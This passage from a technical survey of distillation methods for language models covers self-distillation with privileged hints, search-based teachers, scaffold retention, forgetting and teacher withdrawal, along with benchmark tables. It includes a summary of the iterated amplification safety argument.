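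*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to mathematics, using on-policy self-distillation. The teacher receives a reference solution and scores the student's attempts, with its weights fixed at their starting values. The objective is forward KL, with each token's contribution capped because stylistic words, such as reasoning connectives, otherwise dominated the signal. The table gives average accuracy in percent on three contest benchmarks.

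| Qwen3 model | Before training | Reinforcement learning, best result | Self-distillation, after 100 steps | Self-distillation, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 37.1 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| 4B | 61.2 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8B | 61.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

Self-distillation sampled far less text than reinforcement learning. It used one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while reinforcement learning used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. Its accuracy advantage is convincing only for the smallest model, because for the larger ones it depends on picking the best checkpoint afterwards. When Hossain and colleagues ran the method themselves, it added 3.05 points for the 1.7B model, 1.98 for the 4B and 0.14 for the 8B.

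The help can also come from the student's own attempt. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher sees the result of the attempt, such as an error message or a failed test, and then scores the original attempt again. Tokens that looked reasonable at first can get low scores once the teacher has seen the result.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more local version for long coding sessions. If the model calls a tool that does not exist but still finishes the job, that one mistake among hundreds of calls hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a reminder of the available tools. The hint makes the wrong call less likely and valid calls more likely, and a KL loss moves the model's predictions without the hint towards these new probabilities, for that turn only. Ordinary reinforcement learning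 continues over the whole session. Cursor also used the method for coding style and communication, but gives no separate figure for its effect.

### Search and voting

The best-known example of learning from search is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the game of Go. A neural network suggests moves, and a search explores many continuations before choosing one. The search usually makes better choices than the network alone, so training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's. The loss for a position $s$ is

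$$-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log p_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the search gives to move $a$. The improved network then guides a better search, which becomes the next teacher. The loop stops making progress when the network already predicts what the search will choose. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none, although it still searched during play. AlphaZero later applied the same procedure to chess and shogi.

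Researchers call the general method expert iteration. With language models, the search is often just rejection sampling. The model trains on its own attempts that a program marks as correct, then repeats the process.

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) chose training answers by majority vote instead of using a checking program. Their teacher, Llama 2 70B, rephrased each question before answering it. They sampled the teacher eight times per question and dropped questions without a majority answer. The student then trained on the majority answers, without the rephrasing.

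One task was to join the last letters of several words. The model scored 30.0% unaided and 44.5% with rephrasing, but the student reached 98.0%. This is partly because a majority answer is right more often than a single one. Without the vote, the student scored 87.5%. But most of the gain had little to do with rephrasing, since a control student trained on majority votes over the model's unaided answers reached 69.5%. Practice on the task evidently taught it a lot, and the same effect may explain why Ye and colleagues' students beat teachers that had the prompt.

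Rephrasing clearly helped on a second task, tracking a series of coin flips. The control student scored 54.5%, slightly below the original 56.1%. The student that learned from rephrasing scored 75.7%, close to its teacher's 77.2%, and used 50 tokens per answer instead of 112. Complex mathematics, where the model has to write out its reasoning, did not transfer.

Selection can also help when the teacher is a separate model. In *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sample several solutions from the teacher and choose the correct one that most resembles what the student would write. If all are wrong, they show the teacher the answer and let it try again. The student trains on the chosen solution with forward KL, alongside the usual reverse KL on its own text. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7% to 30.0%, or four more correct answers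 out of 120, but it did not improve on an easier contest.

A teacher can also get extra computation by running some of the model's layers twice, as in *LoOPSD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They search for the best block of layers to repeat, distil the resulting teacher into the ordinary model, then search again on the new model. With reasoning limited to 400 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 42.3% to 79.6%. Most of that gain probably came from learning to finish within the limit, because a teacher given only instructions to be concise raised the score to 76.7%. The repeated layers made more difference on a logic test, where accuracy rose from 42.5% to 56.2%, compared with 43.4% with the concise teacher.

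### Iterated amplification and distillation

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using such a loop for tasks where no program can check the answers. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising the proposal, begins with a trade-off between ability and safety. A system that learns from the long-run results of its actions may become far better at a task than people, but it optimises an imperfect measure of what they want. A system that imitates a person is safer but more limited.

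The post's example is a personal assistant. A human, $H$, trains a model $A_0$ to do the job as $H$ would. $A_0$ is no better than $H$, but it is faster, and $H$ can run many copies. $H$ therefore gives one copy the meeting schedule, another the client's budget, and so on, then combines their work. This larger system should make better decisions than $H$ alone, though at a higher cost. A new model, $A_1$, learns to imitate the whole system, $H$ works with copies of $A_1$, and the process repeats:

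$$A_{t+1} = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(H, A_t)\big)$$

The safety argument is inductive. If $A_t$ acts in the user's interests, then a person who delegates work to copies of it should too. If distillation introduces no new aims, $A_{t+1}$ also acts in the user's interests, and the process can continue to any level of ability. This requires that both delegation and distillation reliably preserve alignment, and that at least some people could solve arbitrarily hard problems by delegating to enough assistants. The post presents these conditions as necessary but probably not sufficient.

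An obvious objection is that errors accumulate. If each round had an independent 99% chance of preserving alignment, 50 rounds would all succeed only 61% of the time. That may be too pessimistic, since $H$ can catch some of the copies' mistakes. In a simple model, let $e_t$ be the share of bad decisions after round $t$. Amplification multiplies existing errors by $a$, and distillation adds new ones at a rate $d$:

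$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + d$$

Suppose $d$ is 1%. If $H$ catches half of the errors, $a$ is 0.5 and the error rate never exceeds 2%. If each decision depends on several copies and their mistakes spread, $a$ might be 1.5, and the error rate would reach 49% after eight rounds.

So the dispute is largely about whether amplification corrects more errors than it spreads. In Go, the rules determine who won, so every round has an outside check. A personal assistant's work has no such check, and copies of one model may share a flaw that comparing them would never reveal. Even with a check, more rounds do not always help. Fan and colleagues ran more rounds only while a new teacher beat the current model on held-out questions, yet one 14-billion-parameter student's score fell from 95.1% after the first round to 93.2% at the end.

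A commenter on the post defends the version that relies purely on imitation. If $A_0$ does nothing and $H$ always works with two copies, then $A_n$ imitates a group of $2^n - 1$ people, or 1,023 after ten rounds. This is reassuring if the imitation is accurate and such a group would be safe. The commenter considers the scheme unsafe if each new model instead tries to maximise the overseer's approval. In an OpenAI post about the idea, Christiano and Amodei described their work on it as preliminary.

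### The information limit

However well training goes, a student cannot reproduce a choice that depends on something it cannot see. Let $z$ be the prompt and the text so far, $R$ the hint, $q_R$ the teacher's next-token distribution given that hint, and $\bar q$ the average of $q_R$ over the hints that are possible given $z$. The average forward KL then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_R\,\|\,p)\big] = \mathbb{E}_R\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_R\,\|\,\bar q)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q\,\|\,p)$$

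This follows from writing $\log(q_R/p)$ as $\log(q_R/\bar q) + \log(\bar q/p)$ and averaging over $R$. The student $p$ appears only in the last term, which is zero when $p = \bar q$, so the best student is the average of the hinted teachers. The other term is the mutual information between the hint and the next token, given $z$. It measures how much the hint helps predict the teacher's next token beyond what the prompt already does, and training cannot remove it.

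Suppose two answers are equally likely given the prompt, and the hint shows the teacher which is right. The teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. The student doesn't see the hint, so it has to match teacher probabilities that are (0.9, 0.1) half the time and (0.1, 0.9) the other half. The best it can do is predict their average, (0.5, 0.5). This average has an entropy, or uncertainty, of 1 bit, while the teacher's probabilities have 0.47 bits, so the student's average forward KL loss cannot fall below 0.53 bits however long it trains. If the student always gave the first answer 0.9, its average loss would be 1.27 bits. With reverse KL, the best prediction in this example is also (0.5, 0.5), with a loss of 0.74 bits.

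*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a perfect teacher passes on nothing. The student writes a string of random bits and succeeds only if they are all the same. The teacher sees the whole string in advance and recommends the student's last bit at every position. A student that followed this advice from the start would always succeed. But the last bit is independent of everything before it, so the average advice at each position is 50–50, which is what the student already does. The student could succeed every time by repeating its own first bit, but the teacher's scores don't train it to do so.

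The limit also affects how training behaves. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps of self-distillation and then fell. The student models increasingly referred to a "reference solution" they had not been given. In one case, a student worked out an answer and then expressed doubt about it because it didn't match the imaginary solution.

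Yang and colleagues argue that this happens because each training example pulls the student towards one particular hint. These pulls cancel out on average, but not fully within the few examples used at each training step. Once the student is close to $\bar q$, they make up most of the training signal, and the student starts to memorise which hint went with which prompt. Yang and colleagues propose using the correctness of the answer to determine whether each token becomes more or less likely, and the hinted teacher only to determine by how much. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on five benchmarks by 4.69 points over its starting level.

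The problem does not appear everywhere. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports no increase in leaked hints during training on TauBench, a test of tool use.

### Methods and facts

The size of the loss depends on how much the hint varies for a given prompt. A system prompt that is the same for every query does not vary, so the minimum loss from missing information is zero, however much the system prompt helps. The same is true of a general method, such as checking units at the end of a calculation. For Cursor's reminder, this minimum is probably close to zero if the list of tools is already in the model's context.

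If the teacher's hint is a fact about one particular case, such as that a customer's parcel arrived on Tuesday, the student can learn only how often parcels arrive on each day. It may also learn to answer too confidently, because it is trained to match the average output of teachers that are given the delivery record and so never answer "I don't know".

Worked solutions fall between these cases. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, so a perfect reasoner would gain no information from the solution. But a student that can't do the derivation can't work out the answer from the problem, just as it couldn't work out a fact about a parcel. It can memorise the answers to its training problems, but that won't help it solve new ones.

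Hossain and colleagues tested what a solution contributes. They cut off attempts that had ended in wrong answers, then made the model continue from the same point with different kinds of help. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Help | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 50 |
| Full solution | 77 | 67 |
| Final answer only | 61 | 59 |
| Reasoning with the answer removed | 51 | 50 |
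| Solution to an unrelated problem | 32 | 37 |

Giving the teacher only the final answer produced more than half the benefit of giving it the full solution. The reasoning without the answer helped the smaller model somewhat and the larger one hardly at all. Much of the teacher's advantage therefore came from knowing the answer, which the student would not have. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, ranks the final answer alone as the riskiest hint, because the student cannot reconstruct it and the teacher has nothing left to work out.

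Yet the students do improve, and some of the improvement seems unrelated to the solution. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that on several benchmarks students learned more when the teacher saw a solution to a different problem. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) also swapped the solutions and concluded that extra context changes how the teacher behaves, whatever that context contains. This fits Hossain and colleagues' measurements for the 1.7B model, where 55% of the divergence between teacher and student came from the format that switches on extended reasoning and only 30% from the content of the solution. The teacher was partly passing on a way of working through problems, which the student can use without any hint.

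Hossain and colleagues therefore train only on attempts that reached the right answer, where the student rarely needs the hint. Instead of a solution, the teacher sees another of the student's attempts, usually one that failed. This method raised accuracy by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three model sizes, including the 8B model, which had gained almost nothing from the standard method. It also takes much more sampling, because the student makes eight attempts at each of 64 problems to get at most 32 usable ones.

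## What the student keeps once the help is removed

Amortisation succeeds only if the student still does well without the help its teacher had. As a formula, retention is

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{base}}{\text{helped teacher} - \text{base}}$$

The base is the original model's score without help, and the base, student and teacher scores all come from the same test. Retention is zero for a student that learned nothing and 100% for one that matches its teacher.

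The retention ratio, which is the student's gain divided by the teacher's, is unreliable when the teacher's gain is small. In Ye and colleagues' mathematics test, the list of lessons added 4 points to an 8-billion-parameter model's score and the student gained 5.9, so retention was 148%. If the teacher's true score were one point higher, retention would be 118%. The ratio also includes gains from anything else the student learned in training, such as the practice behind much of the gain in Yu and colleagues' letter-joining task. To measure the help's contribution, researchers have to train a second student in the same way without it.

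The formula does not measure whether the student retains earlier skills, since a student can keep all of its teacher's gain and still forget how to follow instructions. It is also unsuitable for methods that remove the teacher partway through training and continue training the student on rewards, because the final score then reflects both what the student learned from the teacher and what it learned afterwards.

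### Search scaffolds

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives the most direct test of retention. It trains two-layer transformers with 680,000 parameters from scratch, so that the student can be exactly the same size as the model inside the scaffold.

One task was to write correctly nested strings of 64 brackets, using four kinds of bracket. A harder test set reversed how often each kind appeared. The other task was Sokoban on a five-by-five grid, where the player pushes a box onto a target. Its harder test set contained more puzzles with long solutions.

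The teacher used one of two scaffolds. In the backtracking scaffold, the base model proposed a bracket or a move, and a verifier estimated the chance that the model would finish successfully from there. For example, if a proposal cut that chance from 80% to 20%, the scaffold took it back with 75% probability. The other scaffold, used only for Sokoban, was A\* search, a standard path-finding algorithm. A\* repeatedly expands the position with the lowest total of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. Here it considered only the two moves the base model rated most likely. With A\*, the teacher solved 99% of the ordinary puzzles and 98% of the harder set.

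The students trained on written records of these searches, including the dead ends, and then had to write their own without a scaffold or verifier. Students trained from scratch did worse than the base model, while those fine-tuned from it performed about the same as it did, so their retention was near zero.

Gai and colleagues then checked whether the training was at fault by varying the number of traces from 1,000 to 20,000, the length of training, the trace format, the random seed and the mixture of puzzles. No setting let a student match a teacher of the same size. Mixing in ordinary solutions helped at first, but only by undoing the damage the traces had caused. For the backtracking scaffold, accuracy levelled off at about the base model's score once ordinary solutions made up 30% of the data.

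Larger students did better. With the backtracking scaffold, the largest student outperformed the teacher on both tasks. With A\* search, the gap between student and teacher shrank from 65 points to 13, but no student matched the teacher.

Gai and colleagues also tried a simpler scaffold on the bracket task. When a verifier detects a mistake, it deletes the last four tokens and the model writes them again. On ordinary strings, the base model scored 94.7%, the teacher with a perfect verifier 99.6%, and the best student 97.0%. The student therefore kept 47% of the teacher's gain over the base model, although Gai and colleagues say that it recovers the teacher's accuracy. On the harder set, the base model scored 65.0%, the teacher 87.3%, and the same student 67.7%, so it kept only 12% of the gain. This student still had some help, because a program deleted four tokens whenever the student wrote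 the signal to backtrack.

### Eighty-five calls in one answer

Gai and colleagues ran a more realistic test on competition mathematics, using Qwen3-1.7B without extended reasoning. Their scaffold arranges calls to the model in a tree. At the bottom, the model makes many independent attempts at the problem. At each higher level, each call reads a few solutions from the level below and writes a new one, until only one remains. The largest tree starts with 64 attempts and merges them four at a time, which takes 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls.

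This tree raised accuracy from about 31% to 43.6%. The students had to write the attempts and the final solution as one long response, and they levelled off near 36%. Retention was therefore about

$$\frac{36 - 31}{43.6 - 31} \approx 40\%$$

That figure overstates how much the students kept, because it compares the best teacher with the level that students reached across trees of several sizes. Accuracy collapsed for students trained on trees with three levels of merging, including the 85-call tree. Students trained on the smallest trees kept most of the teacher's gain, but that gain was smaller. The test set had only 500 problems, so the student's score could easily be off by two points, which would change retention by 16 points.

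Training more of the student's weights added at most 2.2 points. Switching to Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter student, raised the score above the teacher's. However, Qwen3-4B is much better at mathematics than Qwen3-1.7B before any distillation, so outscoring a teacher built on a weaker model does not show that it absorbed the scaffold. Its retention should be measured from its own unaided score.

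Some scaffolds produce traces that are too long to distil in this way. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write mathematical proofs, showed no clear gain from trees of five to seven calls. A tree of 40 calls helped, but its full trace was about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times what the model can read at once.

### The complexity argument

Gai and colleagues argue that a student can fail because no setting of its weights would reproduce what the scaffold computes. Their proof concerns a network of points joined by one-way links, and the task is to decide whether a route exists from one given point to another. It goes as follows:

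1. Looking up a single link is easy. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can do it with a fixed number of layers, however large the network. Such circuits, if their size grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, make up the class AC⁰.
2. A simple search can build the answer from these lookups. It finds every point one link from the start, then every point two links away, and so on. With $N$ points, it needs at most $N^2$ lookups and an amount of memory proportional to $N$.
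3. A transformer with a fixed number of layers has limited power. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, circuits in the class TC⁰ can do anything it can do in one pass. These are like AC⁰ circuits but can also take majority votes. A short chain of reasoning doesn't help if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, because a circuit can then check every possible chain at once.
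4. Route-finding is one of the hardest problems in the class NL, which contains the yes-or-no problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory. If TC⁰ circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in NL.
5. Complexity theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that NL is not contained in TC⁰.

So if the conjecture is true, no student of this kind can give the right answer for every network, although a scaffold can do so with a model that only looks up links. But this argument explains less of the experimental results than one might expect.

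The main difficulty is that the proof covers only students that write very little, while the students in the experiments wrote out long searches. A long enough chain of reasoning can carry out the search step by step, so the theorem does not rule out success for these students. They may have failed because errors built up over long traces. Gai and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's traces and did not test whether on-policy distillation would do better. The backtracking students also had to predict the verifier's scores, which the teacher got from outside the base model.

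Their experiment on longer reasoning shows that length matters. A model learned to simplify arithmetic expressions with 20 operators, one operation at a time, writing out only the first part of the calculation before giving an answer. Its unaided accuracy jumped when the written part grew from 18 steps to 19, and then matched the accuracy of the same model with a scaffold that checked each step. But the model needed to write out almost the entire calculation to reach that accuracy. It also learned from correct solutions rather than traces of the scaffold, so the experiment did not test distillation.

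The success of larger students fits the idea of limited capacity, but the theorem does not predict it. The proof already allows the student's size to grow polynomially with the size of the input, so a student several times larger would still fail on some large enough network. Five-by-five Sokoban has a finite number of positions, and a big enough model could in principle memorise the answer to each.

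The theorem also concerns the worst case, and typical problems can be far easier. In a random network of 100 points where each possible link exists with probability one half, the chance that no two-link route joins two given points is $(3/4)^{98}$, less than one in a trillion. A student could therefore use a fixed-depth circuit to check only for routes of one or two links and almost never be wrong. Nobody knows how close competition mathematics is to the worst case, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether a student will keep 40% of the gain or 90%.

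### What worked solutions add

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) examines what students learn in self-distillation from a worked solution in the teacher's prompt, tracing its effect through to the student's unaided answers. The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models have a thinking mode, in which they write out extended reasoning before the answer. Qiu and Agarwal switched it on or off separately for the teacher, the student in training and the final test.

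The teachers were able to use the solutions. On problems that each model had failed 12 times in a row, their accuracy was 41% to 64% with the solution and at most 3% without it. But more than half of the improved answers depended on the supplied text and were not complete derivations. Solutions also raised the teachers' success rate at recovering from a student's mistake by 22.5 to 26 points.

Teachers with the solution were much worse at noticing the mistakes. When asked whether a partial answer was correct so far, they flagged only 13% to 25.5% of those that contained an error. In most settings, the divergence between the teacher's and student's token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance. A teacher can evidently follow the solution to a correct answer without working out where the student went wrong.

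The table gives the 1.7-billion-parameter student's average accuracy on five contests, in percent, after 100 training steps. Every teacher had the worked solution.

| Teacher's thinking mode | Student's mode in training | Tested with thinking off | Tested with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 8.7 | 36.3 |
| Off | Off | 5.8 | 37.1 |
| Off | On | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| On | Off | 8.5 | 41.6 |
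| On | On | 7.7 | 33.8 |

Only pairing a thinking teacher with a student that trained without thinking produced a substantial gain. The reverse pairing almost destroyed the student's ability to solve problems in thinking mode. Using thinking mode for both lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, although Zhao, Xie and colleagues had reported a gain of more than 5 points for the same model after 100 steps. Qiu and Agarwal rewrote the training code and tested on a different set of contests, so the method may be sensitive to these details.

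Next they removed the solution from the teacher's prompt and changed nothing else. The teachers used thinking, and the students trained without it. When tested with thinking off, students whose teacher lacked the solution scored higher than students whose teacher had it, by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points from the smallest model to the largest, though the first difference could be chance. If the solution had been responsible for the gains, removing it should have made them smaller. With thinking on, the differences were small and in both directions.

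Qiu and Agarwal conclude that the thinking mode was the real source of help, and call the effect "reasoning arbitrage". By that account, the helped teacher in the retention formula is the same model in thinking mode. The smallest model scored 8.7% with thinking off and 36.3% with it on. After learning from a teacher without the solution, it scored about 9.9% with thinking off, so it kept only about 4% of the gain. The larger students gained much more. In longer runs of about 16 passes over small sets of questions, teachers without the solution raised the two larger models' contest scores by 16 to 23 points with thinking off.

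Students practiced on sets containing only questions that a model had failed 16 times with thinking off. Even after about 16 passes, they solved these questions only 3% to 7% of the time with thinking off, compared with 62% to 78% with it on. The sets had as few as 11 questions, which allowed only 6 to 30 updates, so longer training might have done more.

Some evidence suggests that giving the teacher solutions can help. A variant called Purified OPSD discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution text alone and keeps the student closer to the original model. When both teacher and student have thinking on, the solution is the only initial difference between them, so the student would learn nothing from a teacher without it. In that setting, students trained with the variant scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the original models, while those trained with the standard method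 scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below them.

Qiu and Agarwal also trained students directly on verified corrections of their mistakes. The students got better at predicting the corrections, but after an error they recovered no more often than students trained in the standard way. This was a small pilot, with 20 to 25 test questions per model, and the original models already got about 90% of them right.

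### New skills against old ones

Training a model on a new skill can damage its old ones. Zuin, Huet and colleagues measured both effects in *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), using 1,200 training runs with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral 3 3B. They call the accuracy gained on a new task "acquisition" and the average change on five general benchmarks "retention", so negative retention means the model has forgotten some of what it knew.

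Three of the five tasks were ordinary: calling software tools, answering chemistry questions, and finding coordinates from directions such as "two cells north". The other two contradicted what the models had learned before. One rotated the compass, so that north meant east, and the other used arithmetic in base 9. The prompts never mentioned the new rules, so the models had to learn them from training.

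Each cell in the table shows the gain on the new task, then the change on the general benchmarks, both in points for Qwen2.5-7B. In self-distillation, the teacher saw a full reference solution, and either the teacher or the student wrote the training text. These runs used forward KL.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation, teacher writes | Self-distillation, student writes |
|---|---|---|---|
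| Tool use | +25 / −3.4 | +28 / −2.3 | +27 / −1.7 |
| Chemistry | +36 / −5.7 | +33 / −0.8 | +36 / −2.4 |
| Directions | +72 / −7.7 | +61 / −1.6 | +54 / −0.6 |
| Rotated directions | +97 / −13.1 | +88 / −1.8 | +26 / −0.8 |
| Base-9 arithmetic | +59 / −7.9 | +51 / −2.8 | +34 / −3.3 |

Fine-tuning directly on the reference solutions usually improved performance on the new task the most, and always caused the most forgetting. Self-distillation improved it less but preserved much more of the models' general ability. Shenfeld and colleagues said that their version of self-distillation consistently outperforms fine-tuning. Zuin and colleagues find that this is true of the trade-off between learning the new task and keeping general ability, but not of performance on the new task alone.

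On the two contradictory tasks, students did clearly worse when they wrote their own training text, as in on-policy methods, than when the teacher wrote it. A student that treats north as up writes its answers that way, so the teacher scores text in which the new rule hardly appears. When the teacher wrote the text, the student was trained on examples of the new rule in use.

The teacher also improved when Zuin and colleagues moved its weights a fixed fraction of the way towards the student's after each step. A small fraction helped on most tasks, because the teacher could build on what the student had learned. But a large one often ruined training, because the teacher picked up the student's errors and taught them back. The best fraction varied by task and model, which may be why earlier papers differ on whether a teacher should stay fixed.

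The general benchmarks hardly test arithmetic, so their scores probably understate how much the contradictory tasks harm the student. Qwen2.5-7B answered 91% of the arithmetic problems correctly in ordinary base 10, but a student that has learned to treat unlabelled numbers as base 9 will presumably get many of them wrong.

### Why the answer alone did not teach base 9

Zuin and colleagues repeated the base-9 task with only the final answer in the teacher's prompt, and the benefit of a moving teacher disappeared. To find out why, they checked the models' intermediate calculations. Some steps show which base a model used, since 12 − 4 is 7 in base 9 but 8 in base 10. The table gives the percentage of these steps that were right in base 9.

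| Teacher's prompt | Teacher before training | Student, fixed teacher | Student, teacher moving 5% per step | Student, teacher moving 25% per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 18 | 7 | 89 | 100 |
| Final answer only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Even with a full solution to read, the original teacher mostly worked in base 10, but it wrote some base-9 steps. The student learned these, and the moving teacher then wrote more of them. When given only the answer, the teacher had to supply its own working and used base 10 throughout, so there were no base-9 steps for the student to learn.

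The information limit cannot explain this failure, because the base was the same for every problem and students of the fully informed teacher learned it. The final answer was also enough to produce gains in chemistry, where the models already knew how to reason about the questions, although the gains were smaller than with full solutions.

### Restoring forgotten skills

Distillation can also restore what a model has forgotten, using a version from before the forgetting as the teacher. Thinking Machines tried this with Qwen3-8B, which they were training to answer questions about a company's internal documents.

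| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

Mixing chat data into the training prevented most of the damage, but the model learned less about the documents. On-policy distillation from the original model then recovered four of the six points lost on instruction following. The score on the documents also rose. The teacher had learned less about them than the student had, so it cannot have supplied the missing facts. Distillation may have made the student better at answering questions with what it had already learned.

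The choice of prompts probably matters a great deal. Thinking Machines used general chat prompts for the repair, so the old model was unlikely to overwrite what the student knew about the documents. An earlier checkpoint can also erase new skills if the prompts call for those skills, as happened when Li and colleagues used R1-Distill-1.5B to teach its own improved version.

Thinking Machines found that fine-tuning a model on its own earlier answers made it worse at following instructions. On average, this training should change nothing, because the answers come from the distribution the model already has. But each batch is a small sample that differs a little from the full distribution, and the model moves towards those chance differences. In on-policy distillation, the teacher stays fixed, so training corrects the student when it drifts.

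Z.AI included a similar repair in the training of GLM-5, which had separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, agentic work and general use. To limit forgetting between stages, the developers used on-policy distillation with checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers.

### Withdrawing the teacher during training

A teacher can also help a student through the hardest part of reinforcement learning and then be removed. In the usual method, the model attempts each task several times, and training favours the attempts that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, none beats the average, so the model learns nothing from that task. A teacher that scores individual tokens can still guide the student when this happens.

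Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, tie the strength of this guidance to the student's progress. The weight on the distillation loss is

$$\lambda = \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{student's recent success rate}}{\text{teacher's success rate}},\ 0\right)$$

If the teacher succeeds 80% of the time and the student 20%, the weight is 0.75. Once the student catches up, training drops the teacher permanently and continues with ordinary reinforcement learning. The teacher can be smaller than the student, since it only has to be better at the start.

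They tested the method, called GATS, on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. The teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, already trained on each task, and the student had 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 40.9% |
| Student before training | 9.2% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 53.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a permanent teacher | 39.1% |
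| GATS | 64.8% |

The permanent teacher kept the student close to the teacher's level, well below what the student could reach alone. The GATS student kept improving after its teacher was removed. The retention formula does not apply to this student, for which it gives 176%, because much of the gain came from rewards. Nobody measured how much of the teacher's guidance survived.

The evidence that the adaptive weight is better than a good fixed schedule is weaker. On one test from each environment, GATS averaged 69.7%, and a weight that fell to zero over the first 20 updates averaged 68.3%. Schedules of 40, 60 and 80 updates did worse, but erratically. On the science tasks, success was 47% with 20 updates, 30% with 40 and 45% with 60. This suggests that results vary widely between training runs, and Huang and colleagues evaluated only one trained model for each schedule.

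The cleanest evidence on withdrawing the teacher comes from *RELAY* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The students answered medical and scientific questions, and a judge model scored each answer against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should include or avoid. The teacher was a fixed copy of the original model that could read the rubric. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions for 200 steps of combined distillation and reinforcement learning, then copied the checkpoint into four runs that differed only in what happened to the teacher. The table gives each run's average score over steps 360 to 390, minus the score just before the split.

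| Teacher after step 200 | Later gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Removed | 5.06 |
| Kept at 30% of its strength | 4.11 |
| Replaced by a copy of the current student | 3.76 |
| Kept at full strength | 2.88 |

All four students shared the same earlier training, so chance variation in that training cannot explain the differences between them, although each result comes from one run. Removing the teacher did not undo the earlier progress. By then, distillation and reinforcement learning were changing the weights in almost unrelated directions, so training the student to match the teacher did little to raise its reward.

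When the teacher is removed seems less important than whether it is removed. Zheng and colleagues remove the teacher automatically when the distillation loss stops falling quickly, which happened at step 171 in this setting. That student scored 46.8 on the final medical test, compared with 45.8 when the teacher was removed at step 140 and 46.4 when it was removed at step 200. A student that kept its teacher throughout scored 44.2, and one that never had a teacher scored 42.2.

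The teacher still had most of its advantage when it was removed. It scored 90.5 with the rubric in its prompt, while the student scored 40.4 without it at step 140. The student had gained at most about 8 points during this stage, or about 14% of the original gap, and reinforcement learning alone produced a gain of 5.6 points over the same period. Much of the remaining gap was probably impossible to close, because each rubric describes a good answer to one particular question and the student never sees it.

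## What is lost while benchmark scores hold up

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) argues that a student that scores about as well as its teacher may not have all the teacher's abilities or be able to replace it, because a benchmark measures only some of what a model does.

### Equal scores, different models

Wang describes distillation as a lossy projection. In mathematics, a projection keeps some dimensions of an object and drops the rest, as a shadow keeps an outline and drops depth. Let $\Phi(M,x)$ be a list of everything relevant that one could observe about a model $M$ on an input $x$, such as its answer, its confidence and whether it refuses. Let $P_A$ pick out the items that training or testing uses. For a teacher $T$ and a student $S$, distillation aims for

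$$P_A\,\Phi(S,x) \approx P_A\,\Phi(T,x)$$

The items that $P_A$ leaves out can still differ. For a particular ability $c$, Wang defines the loss as

$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_c}\big[d_c\big(\phi_c(T,x),\,\phi_c(S,x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\phi_c$ is the item that reveals the ability, $\mathcal{D}_c$ is a set of inputs on which the ability matters, and $d_c$ measures the difference between the teacher and the student. The loss is the average of this difference over those inputs.

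Suppose a medical benchmark has 90 questions about common illnesses and 10 about rare ones. The teacher gets 81 of the common questions and 9 of the rare ones right, while the student gets 88 and 2, so both score 90%. In a clinic where half the questions concern rare illnesses, the teacher would still be right 90% of the time, but the student only 59%. If $d_c$ is 1 when exactly one of the two models is right and 0 otherwise, the loss on rare illnesses, measured as the average of $d_c$ over those questions, is at least 0.7.

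This formula counts any difference as a loss, including the student's better answers on common illnesses. Wang accepts that some of a teacher's behaviour is not worth keeping, and asks developers to report the losses that matter for the student's intended use. Wang argues from other people's measurements, which vary in quality. Many studies cover refusals, though they often compare the student with the wrong starting model. A few cover confidence and the range of solutions a student can find, and there is very little on rare knowledge.

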